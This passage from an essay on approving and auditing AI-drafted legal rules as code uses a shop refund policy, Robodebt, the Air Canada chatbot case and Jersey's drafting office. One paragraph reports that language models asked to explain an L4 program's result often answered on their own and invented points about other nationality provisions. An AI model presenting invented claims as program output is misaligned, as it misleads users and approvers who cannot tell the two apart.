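Robodebt shows that an agency can have a correct legal warning on file and still apply the wrong rule for years. An approval process therefore has to record objections and make someone responsible for answering them. The scheme also made people disprove a presumption, as a refund program does when it assumes that an approval was never given because it wasn't recorded.

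The Air Canada decision suggests that a customer who gets a wrong answer can hold the retailer responsible, whatever software produced or checked the answer. A solver's "Valid" result might help show that the retailer took care, but it wouldn't make the answer true. The retailer might recover its losses from the vendor in a separate dispute if their contract allows it.

Warnings to users help only in some settings. Jersey's financial regulator is developing a chatbot for the firms it supervises. According to Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office, the regulator can tell those firms not to rely on the chatbot and can discipline them if they do. The drafting office has no such power over the public, so it would endorse a chatbot only if a reliable logical system worked out the answers. The retailer has similar authority over its clerks but not over its customers.

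### The approval record

A legislature leaves debates and reports that help courts interpret a statute later. He and colleagues point out that the principles used to train AI models usually have no comparable record. A formal version can have one if the company writes down its choices at the time. For the refund rule, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Refund policy, section 3, sentences 1 and 2, version in force since 1 March |
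| Rules | `ban_broken` from sentence 1, `duty_broken` from both sentences |
| Assumptions | "The same day" ends at midnight in the shop's time zone; refunds on one order are not added together |
| Draft | Name and version of the model, date, full prompt, unedited output |
| Reviewers | The head of customer service for the reading, a named developer for the code |
| Objections | The auditor wanted refunds on one order added together; the head of customer service refused and gave reasons |
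| Tests | Six cases with expected verdicts, including a refund of exactly 500 euros |
| Appeal | A clerk can ask a manager who did not approve the rule to review a verdict |
| Next review | When the policy changes, a court or appeal rejects the reading, or someone edits the code |

Mohun and Roberts recommend a one-to-one correspondence between the coded rules and the text, so that auditors can compare them. The source entry can't always match one rule to one passage. One sentence on closing complaints became five rules, and an exception late in Ryanair's policy had to go into a rule from its beginning. Each rule should therefore list every passage it depends on. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider move in research away from literal translation, which makes the entry for assumptions more important.

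The source also needs dates. In an example from Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office, today's law determines whether someone can build a garden shed, but whether they must knock down a shed built last year depends on the law when it was built. The retailer likewise has to keep old versions of the refund rule, because a clerk may appeal in June against a verdict on a refund from February.

The record should contain the draft itself, because the same model and prompt may not produce it again. Horner and colleagues got different outputs even after fixing the random seed and setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The prompt should still be recorded so that, if a reviewer discovers that it made the model drop exceptions, the company can find and check every other rule drafted with it.

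The appeal has to reach someone who can change the rule as well as the verdict. Mohun and Roberts ask for review by a human and for ways to report faulty code. They also note that the EU's data protection regulation allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only in limited circumstances. Dismissing a clerk because of a solver's verdict would very likely count as such a decision. If the clerk wins the appeal because the reading was wrong, the retailer should rerun past cases with the corrected rule. In Robodebt, successful appeals helped the people who made them, but the same calculation continued for everyone else.

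### Approval by someone who can't read the logic

The head of customer service knows what the refund rule is for but probably can't read SMT-LIB. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office has worked on a similar problem with a free visualiser. A drafter rewrites a provision as "if" and "then" statements in English. Software then converts them into a simple form of L4, a programming language for law, and draws a map of the conditions. A policy officer clicks on each condition to mark it as met or not met, and the map shows whether the legal effect follows.

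For the ban on unapproved refunds, the map would have three conditions: the clerk issued the refund, it was above 500 euros, and no manager had approved it. That makes eight combinations, and only one is a breach. A manager can check all eight in a few minutes without reading any code. With 20 independent conditions, there are more than a million combinations, so the manager can only check a sample.

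Errors in the conditions inside a map's boxes can also go unnoticed. The person using the map decides whether a refund is "above 500 euros", so the map would look the same if the payment system's code used "at least 500". The manager needs test cases with actual amounts, run on the code that the shop will use. A missing exception is even harder to notice, because a condition that nobody encoded has no box. The manager has to compare the map with the whole policy, not just the sentence it came from.

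Another risk is that a language model asked to explain the formal version may add claims of its own. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office and the L4 team tried this with one subsection of the British Nationality Act. The models were very good at extracting facts from a user's question, and the L4 program worked reliably when those facts were correct. But when the models explained the result, they frequently answered the question themselves and invented points about other nationality provisions. A non-expert could not have told which parts came from the program. Explanations for an approver should therefore come from fixed templates, or from a model whose wording someone has checked against the formulas.

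A reviewer who can't read the logic can approve the interpretation, but can't approve the code alone. Witt and colleagues separate technical validation from legal alignment, and approval can follow the same division. The head of customer service signs off on the assumptions and the expected verdict in each test case. The developer certifies that the code produces those verdicts, that each rule matches the approved reading, and that nothing else in the file affects the result. Mohun and Roberts warn that an attacker could alter coded rules, so the record should include a checksum, a short value that changes if anyone edits the file. The payment system can refuse to load any version whose checksum doesn't match the one both people signed.
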